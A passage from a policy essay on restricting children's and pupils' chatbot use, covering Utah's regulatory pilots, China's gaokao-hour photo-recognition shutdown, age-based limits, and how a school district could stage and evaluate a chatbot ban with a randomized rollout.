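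An institution can limit the extra use by capping the number of users, restricting the tool to particular exercises or requiring a referral, but each limit makes the tool less attractive to people who might use ChatGPT instead. Too much supervision, such as the three extra approvals the healthcare marketing team needed for every piece of writing, can also mean that nobody wants to use the tool.

Utah has tried to allow supervised products in areas where the law might otherwise block them. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to temporarily relax particular rules or penalties for a company, on conditions the state sets. ElizaChat, an app meant to give teenagers mental health support through their schools, got one of the first agreements. In January 2026 Utah announced another pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.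 Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system works without that check.

Starting with close supervision and relaxing it as results come in is a sensible way to run a pilot. But we can't learn much about displacement from the prescription pilot, because people can't renew a prescription through ChatGPT. A school mental health app would be a better test. Researchers could compare schools that offer it with similar schools on a waiting list, and ask pupils at both how often they confide in general-purpose chatbots. There seem to be no published results of this kind from Utah.

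A law can also allow a supervised use of AI before any authorised product is available. Adam's Law lets a companion chatbot diagnose or treat a child if its maker designed it for that purpose and it is subject to both FDA device regulation and federal health privacy law. No such product had FDA authorisation by September 2026, so a general-purpose chatbot is probably still the easiest choice for a Californian teenager who wants to talk to an AI about depression.

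### Switching off the consumer product for a while

In June 2025, several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during the hours of the *gaokao*, the national university entrance exam. About 13 million students had registered for it. A student who photographed a question couldn't get one of these chatbots to answer it from the picture.

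This design blocks displacement by restricting AI use in the institution and in the consumer product at the same time. It suited the exam because everyone sat it on the same few days, a handful of companies supplied most of the chatbots, and photographing a question is the quickest way to cheat. The companies could leave the rest of the chatbot running. We can't tell how much cheating the shutdown prevented, since exam halls already ban phones and a student could have typed the question instead.

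Everyone else in China also lost the feature during those hours, including university students with their own work to finish. That is a minor inconvenience for a few days a year. Doing the same for homework would be much more disruptive, because pupils work every evening at different times, and adults would be unlikely to accept a nightly shutdown.

For homework, restricting one age group makes more sense than restricting certain hours for everybody. Using age signals from phones, a company could stop its chatbot from writing complete essays for a 12-year-old but still allow it to write them for the child's parents. New York legislators went further with companion chatbots. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that they passed a bill in June barring companies from offering these chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

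Restrictions on an age group can easily reach further than legislators intend. California now requires social media companies to either stop offering "addictive" features to under-16s or keep those users off the platform. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected the bill's broad definition to amount to a full ban on social media for under-16s. Newsom's objection to AB 1064 was very similar, yet he signed the social media bill.

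A narrow restriction answers much of the objection that bans push children to other products. Turning off one feature for one age group leaves children with the rest of the product, so they have less reason to lie about their age or find another app. The restriction also has to cover all the main suppliers, or children will use a chatbot that still has the feature. It will never cover models that people can download and run themselves, but few 12-year-olds are likely to set one up if the ordinary app still does most of what they want.

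### How to stage a ban and see what moves

A school district, employer or state can learn much more from a ban if it plans the evaluation before the ban begins. Suppose a district with 40 schools wants to ban chatbots for pupils under 14.

A school district planning to ban an AI use should first measure pupils' use outside school, because nobody can reconstruct that figure later. A confidential survey could ask the same pupils each term how many minutes they spent using AI at school and at home in the previous week, and what they used it for. Parents can't answer for them, since most seem not to know. If some families agreed to share records from their children's phones, the district could check whether pupils' answers were roughly right.

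Next, the district could choose 20 schools at random to begin the ban in September and have the other 20 begin a year later. General growth in chatbot use would affect both groups, so the difference in home use between them would show the ban's effect. Siblings at different schools could distort the comparison, because parents who hear about the ban may set one rule for both children. Choosing whole neighbourhoods instead of single schools would reduce this problem.

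Even 40 schools would give only a rough estimate. Suppose the district surveys 100 pupils at each school, the ban cuts school use by 30 minutes a week, and weekly home use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. Because pupils at the same school resemble one another, the 2,000 pupils in each group might give only as much information as about 340 unrelated pupils. The margin of error on the difference in home use would then be about nine minutes. Divided by the 30-minute cut in school use, that is a margin of about 0.3 on the displacement rate.

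If home use were 12 minutes higher under the ban, the estimated rate would be 0.4, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.7. If pupils' home use in the survey before the ban is a good guide to their later use, adjusting for it might cut the margin of error from 0.3 to about 0.2.

The district should also decide beforehand which results would change the rule. To do this, people must agree how much worse home use is than school use, which they will find easier to discuss honestly before they see the results. If they agree that home use is twice as bad, the break-even rate is 0.5. The district could then promise to keep the ban if the whole plausible range is below 0.5, replace it if the whole range is above 0.5, and otherwise continue the comparison for another year. Without such a promise, supporters and critics of the ban can each claim that a rate of 0.4 proves them right.

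Finally, the ban needs an end date that falls after the results arrive. Judging by the phone-pouch study, one year may be too short. Two school years would be better, followed by a public vote informed by the results. Requiring a vote reduces the risk that a ban that works will expire automatically because the school board is distracted or divided.

The evidence on classroom tools is too mixed to justify banning chatbots in every school at once, and the schools that wait benefit if the first year shows that the ban needs changing. Some parents will object that the district is leaving half its pupils exposed to harm for the sake of an experiment. They would be right if there were strong evidence that classroom chatbots were hurting children, and the district should then ban them everywhere immediately.

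California's new law gives researchers a similar chance without delaying protection. They can measure children's chatbot use now, before the limits start in July 2027. Afterwards, they can compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, who are similar but don't get the two-hour limit. They should ask about every chatbot a teenager uses, because the limit applies to each operator separately.

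### Which design fits which aim?

The district's best design depends on why it wants to keep chatbots away from pupils under 14.

| Aim | Design that fits | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Protect time with teachers and classmates | A ban in school, defined by function | Pupils still use AI in class through other software or private phones |
| Make pupils practise writing and maths | The same ban, with more practice in class | Pupils do no better in closed-book tests |
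| Protect children from harmful conversations | State duties on consumer products | Harmful conversations at home don't become rarer |
| Delay children's first use of AI | Age limits on consumer products, with parents' help | As many pupils as before start using chatbots by 14 |
| Protect pupils' data | An approved tool under contract | Staff and pupils put school records into private accounts |

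If the aim is to protect class time, an ordinary school ban is enough, even if pupils use AI at home. The district should still define the ban by what the software does. A ban on software that writes or solves pupils' work for them would cover chatbots, as well as the AI summary above a search result and the writing assistant in a word processor, which a ban on "chatbots" would miss. It would still let a pupil with dyslexia have a text read aloud.

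Protecting practice is much harder, because most of the damage seems to happen during homework. The district can't supervise pupils in 10,000 homes, but it can move some of the writing and problem-solving into the school day, where teachers can see it, and set reading for the evening instead. A pupil who has a chatbot summarise the reading loses something too, but still has to write the essay in class. Moving this work into class probably does more for learning than any filter, though it takes time from other lessons.

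A school district has almost no power over what a chatbot says to a lonely 13-year-old at night. Only the company, or a legislature that regulates it, can change that. A California district could still show parents at enrolment how to link their accounts to their children's, so they can lower the time limits or block access. This would take one evening meeting and would also help the district delay children's first use.

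Some of these aims conflict. A supervised chatbot may keep older pupils away from riskier products, but it would introduce many seven-year-olds to chatbots for the first time. The district could therefore offer no AI tools to the youngest pupils and a limited, supervised chatbot to 12- and 13-year-olds, many of whom will already be using ChatGPT at home. It should evaluate the two age groups separately, because success means fewer new users among the youngest pupils and safer use among the older ones.
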